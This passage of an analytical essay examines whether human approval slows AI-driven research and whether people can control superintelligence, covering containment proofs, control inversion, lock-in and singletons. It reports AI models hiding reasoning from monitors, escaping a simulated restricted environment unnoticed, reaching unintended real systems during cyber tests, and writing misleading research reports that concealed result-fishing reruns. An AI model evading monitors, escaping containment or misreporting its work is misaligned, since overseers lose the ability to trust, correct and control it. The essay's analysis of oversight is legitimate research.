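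Luuk's model also included physical tests, each of which took a hundred times as long as a digital one. With physical tests, an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting. Human approval may therefore add little delay to the drug-research programme. Patients have to take a drug for years before anyone can know its long-term effects, and removing the committee would not shorten that time.

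### What economists expect from partial automation

Economists have found a similar pattern in models of whole economies. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019), models production as a large set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. As machines take over more tasks and do them more cheaply, output depends increasingly on the tasks that are hard to automate. Growth can therefore stay moderate even if progress in the automated tasks is very fast.

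*Automation, Partial and Full* (Jakub Growiec, 2022) examines how growth changes when machines take over the last human step in a complex job. While an essential step still needs a person, better machines make human work more valuable, and its scarcity limits growth. Once machines can do the whole job, they can replace human work, and the limit goes away. Automating the last few percent of human work may therefore affect growth more than all earlier automation. Required human approval would be an unusual case in these models, because people would keep the step by choice after machines became able to do it.

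How strict the limit is depends on whether people can substitute one kind of work for another, and Kwa found a way to estimate this from Anthropic's code figures. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI arrived, and code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code, because the other work would take as long as before. Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much. Either they can partly replace other work with code, such as by running ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or much of the new code is worth little.

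Kwa thinks both are true to some extent and estimates that AI has multiplied researchers' output by about 2.5, assuming that it helps only with code. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. AI research as a whole would have sped up less, because it also needs chips. For example, Greenblatt's formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.77 times if researchers' output rises 2.83 times.

### Control without a queue

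People can also keep some control without stopping every cycle. They can review a random sample of the work while the rest continues, keep the right to halt it at any time, or set goals in advance and leave the system to pursue them. None of these has to add time to an ordinary cycle, so h could be close to zero.

Reviewing only a sample of actions is likely to miss rare events. An inspector who checks a random 1 percent of actions has a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs 300 times, but only a 1 percent chance of seeing one that occurs once. That may be good enough for catching sloppy code, but it is much less reassuring for a system that would copy itself to an outside computer only once.

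People can use a right to halt only after they notice a problem, so it does not prevent the problem from arising. If AI works a thousand times faster than people, it does eleven months of human-speed research during an eight-hour night. In the morning the staff can stop further work, but they can't recall a design that has already reached the public. The right is also useless if the staff can't recognise problems in the work of a system far more capable than they are.

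With goals set in advance, people give up correction altogether, and human control with it.

Developers could combine these methods. They might let AI systems work freely within one generation, audit samples of that work, and require human approval only before anyone trains the next generation. The full human delay would then occur once per generation instead of once per action, but people would still miss some of what happened between approvals.

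### How much of the research can AI do?

So far, people remain in AI research mainly because AI cannot do all of it. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that people now mostly choose what to work on, which it describes as a single-digit share of the work. If that were also a single-digit share of the time, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of between 11 and 100 times.

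An Anthropic study shows how small the human part can be. AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

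Inventing a new method without such a convenient score is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the research group Epoch AI's test of whether a model could match a training technique from a recent human paper it had never seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and each was told to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one.

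On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain. Epoch put the figure at 15 percent after accounting for slower training under Sol's method and for score gains from outside the rules. Fable 5's method did not really improve results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training but still did not fully match the human technique, which suggests that having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

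Sol and Fable 5 also wrote misleading reports. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report, while Sol left its own out.

While AI systems report their own results this badly, people who check them are probably speeding up real progress, even though checking takes time. A company that accepted such results unchecked would complete more cycles, but it would build the next generation on methods that have no effect. Careless research of this kind lowers c in the growth equation.

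Epoch tested only one invention, and other recent evidence conflicts with its result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 models choose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. It compared each model with the best of at least two human experts on each of eight research problems. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, it would ease the shortage of chips, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs to run fewer.

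When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of an explosion from better choice of experiments alone rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They rightly call this substitution naive. Their tasks give quick feedback and are easy to score. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate.

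AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects to relying on tasks of this kind, because much of AI research is neither narrow nor easy to verify. It reports two cases in which agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the paper's own authors rejected both results.

Measurements of people working with AI show steady gains. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. In June, METR (2026) had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Stronger models have come out since, but none of these results shows AI running the whole research cycle without people.

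### The price of keeping people in

If AI does become able to run the whole cycle, human approval will be a choice, and companies will look at its price. Suppose two developers have equally good AI. One keeps people in every cycle, and the other does not:

| AI's speed on its own part | Speed-up with 5% human work | Speed-up with 1% human work | Speed-up with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3 |
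| 10 times | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 times | 17 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 91 | 1,000 |

At the top of the table, the careful developer is about 9 percent slower, which it could easily make up for through better reliability. At the bottom, it is 51 times slower. A company could sincerely adopt human review when it slowed development only a little, then find a few years later that the same review was making it fall behind its competitors. The relative slowdown grows just as AI is becoming more powerful and people have more reason to want the review.

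The gap would be smaller if both developers also faced another delay. Suppose each loses a further 5 percent of the original cycle to waiting for chips, which AI can't shorten. With AI a thousand times faster, the careful developer would then be about 10 times faster than before and its rival about 20 times faster. A factor of two is still a large lead, but customers or regulators might be able to offset it, so scarce chips would make it much easier for the careful developer to keep human approval.

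According to *When AI starts writing itself*, Transformer's article on automated AI research, companies have major incentives to take humans out of the loop because the first to automate could gain a decisive advantage. Vinge had the same worry about safety rules, and the problem can arise without a rogue machine. Every developer might drop human review because it expects the others to, even if it could keep people in charge and would prefer to.

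Anthropic says it is in roughly this position. It thinks slowing down would probably be good if that gave the world more time, and expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that one company pausing alone would mainly change who is in the lead.

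## Can people control a system far more capable than they are?

Approvals, audits and off switches help only with a system that people can direct, correct or stop. If nobody can do that to a superintelligence, any singularity driven by one will be out of human control, whatever its makers intended. Some writers claim to have proved that nobody can. Others claim only that people are unlikely to manage it with anything like present methods, and this weaker claim has much better support.

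### A perfect test for harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) is the best-known attempt to prove the claim in its title. It builds on the halting problem, the task of determining from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, running for ever if the procedure predicts that it will stop. The procedure would then be wrong about that program.

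Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also be a perfect test for halting:

1. Suppose there is a test that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether running the program will harm people.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something that certainly harms people.
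3. The new program harms people if T stops. If T runs for ever, the new program never reaches the harmful part.
4. Applying the test to the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
5. Since T and I could be anything, the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no such test.

For example, T might search the whole numbers one by one for a counterexample to some conjecture, and the harmful part might release a toxin. To judge whether this program is dangerous, the test would have to determine whether the conjecture is true, and do the same for every other conjecture that such a search could refute.

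The paper then assumes that a superintelligence can run any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and can take at least one harmful action. It calls a machine containable if some strategy stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. A strategy that did this for every program and input would need the impossible test.

### What the proof leaves open

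The theorem rules out a single test that works on all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, especially those designed to be provable. For example, a program that prints one word and then ends clearly halts, even though no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Computability theory therefore allows developers to run only programs that come with a proof of safety, although they would reject many harmless programs as a result.

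One of the paper's examples, the busy beaver, illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols of any program of its size that eventually stops. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is a busy beaver. When the paper appeared, nobody had settled the question even for machines with five internal states. The record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about forty other machines seemed to run forever, but nobody could prove it. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

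Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think this won't help with superintelligence, because a machine meant to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs a general-purpose programming language and the whole world as its input. The point about language is weak, because a general-purpose language lets people write programs that nobody can verify but doesn't force them to. Engineers wrote seL4, the core of an operating system, mostly in C, which is a general-purpose language, and proved it correct.

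Proving that an AI system is safe requires an exact statement of what "safe" means, and nobody has one for "harms no one" when the system acts on whole economies. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* warns that software can meet its specification perfectly and still fail because the specification overlooked something, though it recommends trying to verify AI systems anyway. Proof is also harder because the leading systems are neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line and did not design with proofs in mind.

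The theorem applies to phone apps as much as to a superintelligence, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't depend on intelligence. Nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, but people are confident enough to use apps anyway. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it rests on what a superintelligence might be able to do, which is a practical matter.

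### Why control might fail in practice

Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by turning off the power, but he also wrote in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the line in a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, and asks how people can keep power over systems more powerful than themselves. He calls this the gorilla problem because the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow.

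Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and that nobody has established otherwise. If people make the decisions, he argues, the system will carry out their mistakes, like a car that stops in the middle of the highway because it was told to, but if the system makes the decisions, people are no longer in charge. Arrangements in between trade one problem for the other. He also offers a paradox in which someone orders a perfectly obedient AI to disobey. The AI cannot comply, because it would have to be both obedient and disobedient.

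The paradox shows only that no person or machine can obey every conceivable order. The dilemma is more serious, but it concerns full control. People can let a system make many decisions by itself and still keep the ability to direct, correct or stop it. They can also misuse that ability without losing it.

Making control last may be harder than making it complete enough. If people had a 1 percent chance each year of losing control permanently, they would have about a 37 percent chance of still having it after a century. With a 0.1 percent chance each year, they would have about a 90 percent chance. Control that seems excellent in any given year could therefore be inadequate over a century.

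The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, divides control into five abilities. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has three arguments that people could not do these things to a superintelligence:

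- Control is adversarial. It sets people against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy, and they would eventually lose whatever restrictions they started with.
- The gap in speed and complexity would make control impossible or meaningless even if the system were perfectly aligned.
- Competition and economic pressure would push developers to weaken their controls and delegate more.

The second argument is the most distinctive because it applies even if the machine is not hostile. Suppose the drug-research programme works fifty times as fast as the board that oversees it. Between weekly meetings, it does almost a year's work. The board can ask for a summary, but the system writes it and decides what to leave out, so the board can still vote no but knows only what the system has told it. If the system's recommendations usually turn out well, the board will also have less and less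 reason to vote no.

This is why Aguirre thinks a superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it. A government that built one to dominate its rivals would end up depending on it. The Anthropic employee who writes the newsletter Import AI thinks that *Control Inversion* "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

Aguirre's first argument depends on the system having some reason to resist. Transpolitica gives the standard reason by comparison with money, which helps almost all people pursue their aims, however different those aims are. Likewise, an AI system can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off or changes the goal, so even a harmless goal could give it a reason to resist. Designers would have to overcome this tendency to build a corrigible superintelligence. The argument doesn't rule that out, but nobody has shown how to do it.

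The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stay near the human level for long. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI system ten times the computing power. The program AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days. If other abilities follow the same pattern, people will have little time to practise controlling systems that are roughly their equals.

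Go is a favourable example for this argument because a program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules immediately determine who won. A system learning to run a health service would get slower and less clear feedback, so it might spend years near the human level.

MIRI also expects a superintelligence to pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. It expects human extinction if researchers build one with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", which leaves open the possibility that better methods could prevent it. Amadori and colleagues similarly describe the extinction doctrine as the view that people are not on track to develop the necessary techniques in time. Even writers who expect the worst are therefore often claiming that the techniques won't be ready in time, and having more time could change their answer.

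### Evidence from 2026

Nobody has had a superintelligence to test, so the evidence concerns weaker systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned goals in its models is unlikely. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that is both hidden and present in every setting. It judges that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe if the company knows about the misalignment or if it appears only in certain settings, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if it is hidden and pervasive. The case for safety therefore relies heavily on the models not having hidden, pervasive misalignment.

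METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

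If that is right, the models' good record so far is weak evidence of whether people could control much stronger ones. The review also has limits. The reviewers called it relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Much of the oversight of AI agents now depends on monitors, often AI models themselves, that review what an agent does and the reasoning it writes down as it works. In December the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some are weakening faster than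 the institute had anticipated.

According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), researchers asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had got past problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is less useful if the agent can do that much reasoning without writing it down.

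In another test, researchers told models to try to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for models tested earlier. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 percent of its runs in the test. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

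These results measure what models can do when told to, and the study has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

During several cybersecurity tests, AI agents reached real systems that their operators had not meant them to access. In the UK AISI's case, nine of 43 runs affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

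One cybersecurity incident went unnoticed for seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents. It discovered the fourth, the one it had missed, in August, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do.

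People dispute what the incidents reveal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress to blame a faulty set-up and not the models' goals, a position it later walked back. The dispute matters less for control than for alignment, because in either case the operators had less control than they thought. They could still stop testing, however. AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests and announced in October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that most testing could resume after security improvements.

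### Using AI to check AI

People could oversee a superintelligence with the help of weaker AI systems that they have good reason to trust, which would examine the stronger system's output. This can work because checking is often easier than creating. For example, a small, simple program can check a formal proof line by line, however brilliant the mathematician or machine that wrote it, as long as the program is reliable.

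Formal proof cannot settle most of what a board wants to know about a drug-research programme. A weaker system could confirm that the programme's statistics are correct and still miss that the programme is studying the wrong disease. People might therefore build a chain of systems, each checking one only slightly stronger than itself, but small errors would add up. If each of ten links independently had a 95 percent chance of passing on a sound judgment, the whole chain would have about a 60 percent chance of doing so.

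Several different checks together would catch more dangerous actions than a single check, provided they fail for different reasons. Three independent monitors that each miss one dangerous action in ten would together miss one in a thousand. If all three came from similar training and shared a blind spot, they might still miss one in ten.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak favours this kind of layered defence. In his essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he argues that no single idea will make AI safe and that people cannot count on an AI scientist to solve the problem in time, though AI should do a growing share of the safety research. In the discussion that followed, he added that some detection would always be necessary if most AI systems were aligned and a small fraction were not.

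Barak has since turned this into a broader proposal, described in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). People would use AI to monitor and control AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. People would then have superintelligent help instead of facing a superintelligence alone.

A lead alone would not be enough. If the misaligned systems are always a year behind and the dangerous level of capability stays fixed, they will reach it a year after the aligned systems do. The proposal works only if the aligned systems keep improving the world's defences, so that the dangerous level rises at least as fast as the misaligned systems improve. According to Mowshowitz, Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path. The plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak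 does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

People would also have to keep control of the aligned systems. If they could no longer correct or stop the systems defending them, they might be safe, but those systems would be aligned without being under human control. The proposal is an improvement because people would have chosen and tested the systems they need to control, but they would still have to work out how to control them.

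Some researchers have become more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will keep AI within human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. However, the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. AISI's survey of expert opinion, *Loss of Oversight*, finds that many experts are hopeful that developers can train models to remain easy to oversee. They disagree about whether such training would carry over from tests to real use, since a model might merely learn to do well in training.

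### One premise, opposite conclusions

If control turns out to be impossible, a singularity driven by superintelligence will be uncontrolled. But the lack of control would be a side effect of the system's capability, not a cause of the singularity. A developer who gave up oversight of a weaker system would not bring superintelligence closer unless the oversight was slowing the work down.

Even if control is impossible, that does not settle what people should do. *No, no, no. What if we’re not doomed that way?* (2019) rejects any attempt to control AI minds, which it compares to beating children into submission. It also disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that intelligence does not make an agent good. Someone who expects a free superintelligence to develop good values would not see the failure of control as a great loss.

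Aguirre (2025) starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion in *Keep the Future Human*, that humanity should "close the gates" to superintelligence and build other kinds of AI. MIRI calls for an aggressive policy response to prevent the catastrophe it expects. Mowshowitz thinks that every plan for building superintelligence either lets AI systems take charge or leads to something worse or unstable, and that the only better plan he knows of is not to build it.

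The two sides disagree about what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do. Someone could share Aguirre's fears but believe that no ban would hold. That person would find neither recommendation very useful, and would probably want to spend the remaining time giving the system good goals before people lost the ability to change them.

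## Could human control spoil or limit the long-term future?

Even if people could keep a superintelligence under control for as long as they liked, they might use it badly. They could ask for too little, or make their present values permanent. A single authority might leave no room for anything it had not planned, or a tyrant might take control of the superintelligence. If any of these outcomes is likely enough, it supports the value claim, that a good posthuman future needs AI outside human control.

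### Goals as narrow as an ant's

A superintelligence would probably have options that no human has ever thought of. Nobody can give an example, because any example would be something a human had thought of. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, uses an analogy instead. In it, ants have somehow aligned humans to do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it, and seven short memoirs by these humans describe the results.

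In the first, humans build bridges for ant colonies and kill anteaters with spears. Ants have no concept of infectious disease, so they never wanted anyone to study it, and the humans never invented medicine. When ants start dying in large numbers, the humans do not know why or whether they should do anything about it, and they carry on with their work while colonies collapse.

The ants might have done better to give the humans more freedom, and each of the next four memoirs describes a different kind. In the first, the humans may do as they like, but they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside the colonies and spear them, sometimes after an anteater has eaten many ants. In the second, the humans may study the world in their spare time but must keep acting as they did before, so they identify the fungus that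 is killing the ants and do nothing about it. In the third, they may only give information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain disease. In the fourth, they may act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony and never develop an antifungal.

Tight limits therefore deprive the ants of medicine, while loose limits allow the anteater farm, which the ants could not have foreseen and could not understand even afterwards.

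In one of the last two memoirs, the ants make the ant hill sacred and leave the humans free to change everything else. Humans fill Mars and many other planets with laboratories that protect the ants on Earth, but no ant can ever leave, because a hill in space would violate the concept of the ant hill. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since an ant that understood physics would be a different creature. If the Council gave up and simply maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own idea of the good rather than theirs.

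Conitzer takes the aim of aligning AI with humans as given and asks what success would look like. He does not conclude that people should set AI free. The ant analogy would be a poor argument for doing so, because ants don't control real humans, who regularly destroy ants' nests to build houses.

Unlike ants, people can also ask for help in revising their goals. A village that has never heard of germs can learn about vaccination from a visiting doctor. The villagers can decide without understanding immunology, as long as they understand that fewer children will die, and they can first watch what happens to a few volunteers. In the same way, people with a standing power to correct a superintelligence could approve one extension of its goals, look at the results and then consider the next, without having to describe the best possible future at the start.

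This works only if people can understand the options at least roughly. Conitzer suspects that some will be beyond them, since people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery. But quantum physics also supports the reply, because patients can sensibly agree to hospital scans that rely on it. A harder case would be an outcome that people could not picture at all, such as a kind of experience that no human brain can have. They might need to enhance their minds before they could judge it. Conitzer rules this out by assumption, so the ants in his analogy never gain better minds, but the merger of people and machines that Kurzweil hopes for would be one way out of the ants' position.

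A worse problem is that an AI system that helps people revise their goals also decides what to explain, so it could lead them, one reasonable step at a time, to goals that it prefers. People could compare the advice of several systems from different makers, though all of them might share a bias. Conitzer thinks that people may still find reasonably good solutions with the help of AI that is advanced but not yet superhuman, or through a long period of reflection if they can avoid a race to superintelligence.

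### The values of 1700, made permanent

If a European government in 1700 had gained control of a superintelligence, it might have ordered it to preserve good order for ever. The ministers would have been sincere, but their good order would have included slavery in the colonies and the legal subjection of wives. Chesterman's study of legal personality, *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), quotes the jurist William Blackstone, who still wrote decades later that "husband and wife are one person, and the husband is that person". People born since would have had no way to reverse the government's command.

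Human control could limit the long-term future through lock-in, a state in which one set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to change. The present may be no better a time for this than 1700 was. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, counts decolonisation, animal rights, environmentalism and the spread of universal human rights among the developments of the last hundred years. A lock-in in 1925 could have prevented them all, and nobody knows which confident beliefs of 2026 will look as bad in 2126 as some beliefs of 1925 do now.

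No past ruler could make values permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that this would become technically possible with artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. An institution with such AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

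The institution would first have to store its values without losing anything. A stored mind, unlike a written constitution, could answer questions that no one had considered in advance. Its owners could protect it from damage by keeping many copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy independently had a 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, the majority of three copies would be wrong there about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

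Next, the institution would have to keep acting on those values. This is harder, because an AI system has to learn, and learning may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that whenever a difficult question came up, the institution could start a copy of the system in its original state, tell it only what it needed to know and follow its judgment. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them debate the question. An extremely cautious institution could stop philosophical or technological progress, so that hard questions would rarely arise.

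The institution would also have to survive the kinds of events that ended earlier regimes. Foreign powers defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, but a world government would have no foreign powers to fear. Leaders die, and their successors want different things, but AI systems need not die. Soldiers and officials can abandon a ruler, but a ruler with loyal AI systems could do without them. If the institution began with overwhelming power, it could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

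Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible. They are more confident about storing values and defending the institution than about preventing drift. Still, apart from the risk of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

They also give reasons why people in charge might want it. AI could speed up politics as well as research, so that a leader might live through many wars and upheavals in an ordinary lifetime. Leaders who wanted merely to survive and keep their positions might have to make society far more stable than it has ever been, and once they had done that, extending the stability by a few centuries might take little extra effort. Leaders could also be in a hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times faster. Robert Kennedy,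 who took part in the negotiations, believed that the Americans would have taken a different and riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

However, the lock-in argument for releasing AI from human control has a serious weakness. An uncontrolled AI system could preserve its own values, because machines don't age and can be reset and copied perfectly. Some critics of the ministers of 1700 later won, but a superintelligence that nobody could correct would have no reason to listen to its critics unless doing so served its goals.

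The danger is also much greater when people set goals once than when they keep the ability to correct them later. In the example, the ministers gave an order that nobody could take back. If each later generation had been able to change it, abolitionists could have campaigned for that, as they did with the law. To succeed, they would have needed access to the controls, or to persuade someone who had it. A ruler who lived for centuries and shared power with nobody could use the ability to correct goals to keep things exactly as they were.

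Some lock-in may be desirable. In an interview quoted in *What is lock in*, Finnveden calls a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. A ban on slavery could meet that definition even if voters remained free to repeal it. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to build an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill similarly recommends keeping the world open to moral experiment and improvement. People who took this advice would still have to make the rules that protect voting or reflection permanent, and they could get those rules wrong.

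### One authority over everything

If a single developer could undo everyone else's precautions by releasing an uncontrolled superintelligence, lasting human control might require a central authority. Nick Bostrom calls the most powerful kind of central authority a singleton. *What is lock in* takes its definition from his 2005 paper, which describes a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI system, as long as it can prevent any rival from displacing it. Bostrom expects intelligent life from Earth to form one eventually. A civilisation that reached the limits of technology and still had several independent powers would be evidence against this prediction.

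Even a well-meaning singleton might prevent the kinds of development that nobody can plan. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) gives a theoretical reason to worry about this. AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this definition leaves out how the goals form in the first place. A newborn baby has no clear aim of learning to talk, and its first sounds mean nothing, but it develops into a speaker with things to say. They use "open-ended intelligence" to mean the process by which many interacting parts organise themselves into new wholes with their own purposes. Examples include evolution, the growth of a brain and the development of a society.

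Their account implies that AI systems limited to goals people give them will lack the most general kind of intelligence. A system with fixed goals that was as good at finding new and worthwhile problems as at solving old ones would be evidence against their account. Current evidence doesn't settle this. For example, the best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests chose experiments well but worked on research problems that people had set.

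The AI researcher Ben Goertzel used their idea to argue against Bostrom. His long review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also titled *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015), compares the growth of an AI mind with that of a child. Children get better at pursuing what they already want, but they also become interested in fundamentally different things. A system built to always maximise its original goals would not develop in this sense. Goertzel expects programmers' goals to serve at most as scaffolding for early systems, and superintelligences to leave those goals behind as they modify themselves.

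Goertzel also predicts that a system free to build any successor it can think of would probably outcompete one limited to successors that share its identity and goals, because it has more designs to choose from. He would be wrong if systems that kept their goals competed just as well over many generations. They might, because a system that has goals for what its successors do could instruct them to compete hard. It would then lose only where winning required a different final goal.

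A fixed goal may also leave more room for development than Goertzel allows. Over fifty years, a mother may keep wanting her daughter to flourish while the mother's own interests and plans change and she learns a great deal about what flourishing is. People could try to give a superintelligence similarly broad goals, but they would need to keep the ability to correct it, since a broad goal is easier to misinterpret.

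Hugo de Garis, a researcher Goertzel also cites, argues that matter can support far more computing than a human brain does, so any partnership of people and machines must either hold back the machine part to keep a balance or become almost entirely non-human. Goertzel sees some truth in this but replies that humans have not made ants or bacteria obsolete. A large non-human civilisation could perhaps exist alongside a smaller human one. If people kept a veto over the larger civilisation, they would limit it only to the extent that they used the veto.

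Goertzel does not reject central control entirely. He has proposed an "AGI Nanny", a temporary AI guardian that would protect humanity from its own technology while more advanced AI emerged at a measured pace. He admits it would be a police state of a sort. The proposal needs some assurance that the guardian would step down, because an authority strong enough to police the world's technology could also refuse to give up power.

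Wolf Tivy argues in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) that no such authority could last. Minds and governments, he says, are only ever partly unified, and mostly when they face an outside threat. A singleton would face none, so its parts would start to compete, as armies, industries and cities do within a state, and two of its data centres might end up in armed conflict. Its values would decay too, because the more a value changes the world, the less the world resembles the one in which that value made sense. Tivy gives the example of liberty, which Americans valued in the eighteenth century and which has become an ambiguous concept because it succeeded.

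He therefore expects any singleton, human or artificial, to lose its unity and its values. In its place he predicts an ecosystem of posthuman beings who struggle, reproduce and guess at what is worth wanting. "If AGI works, it will cause human extinction", he writes, though he still favours slowing down so that more of humanity's legacy carries over.

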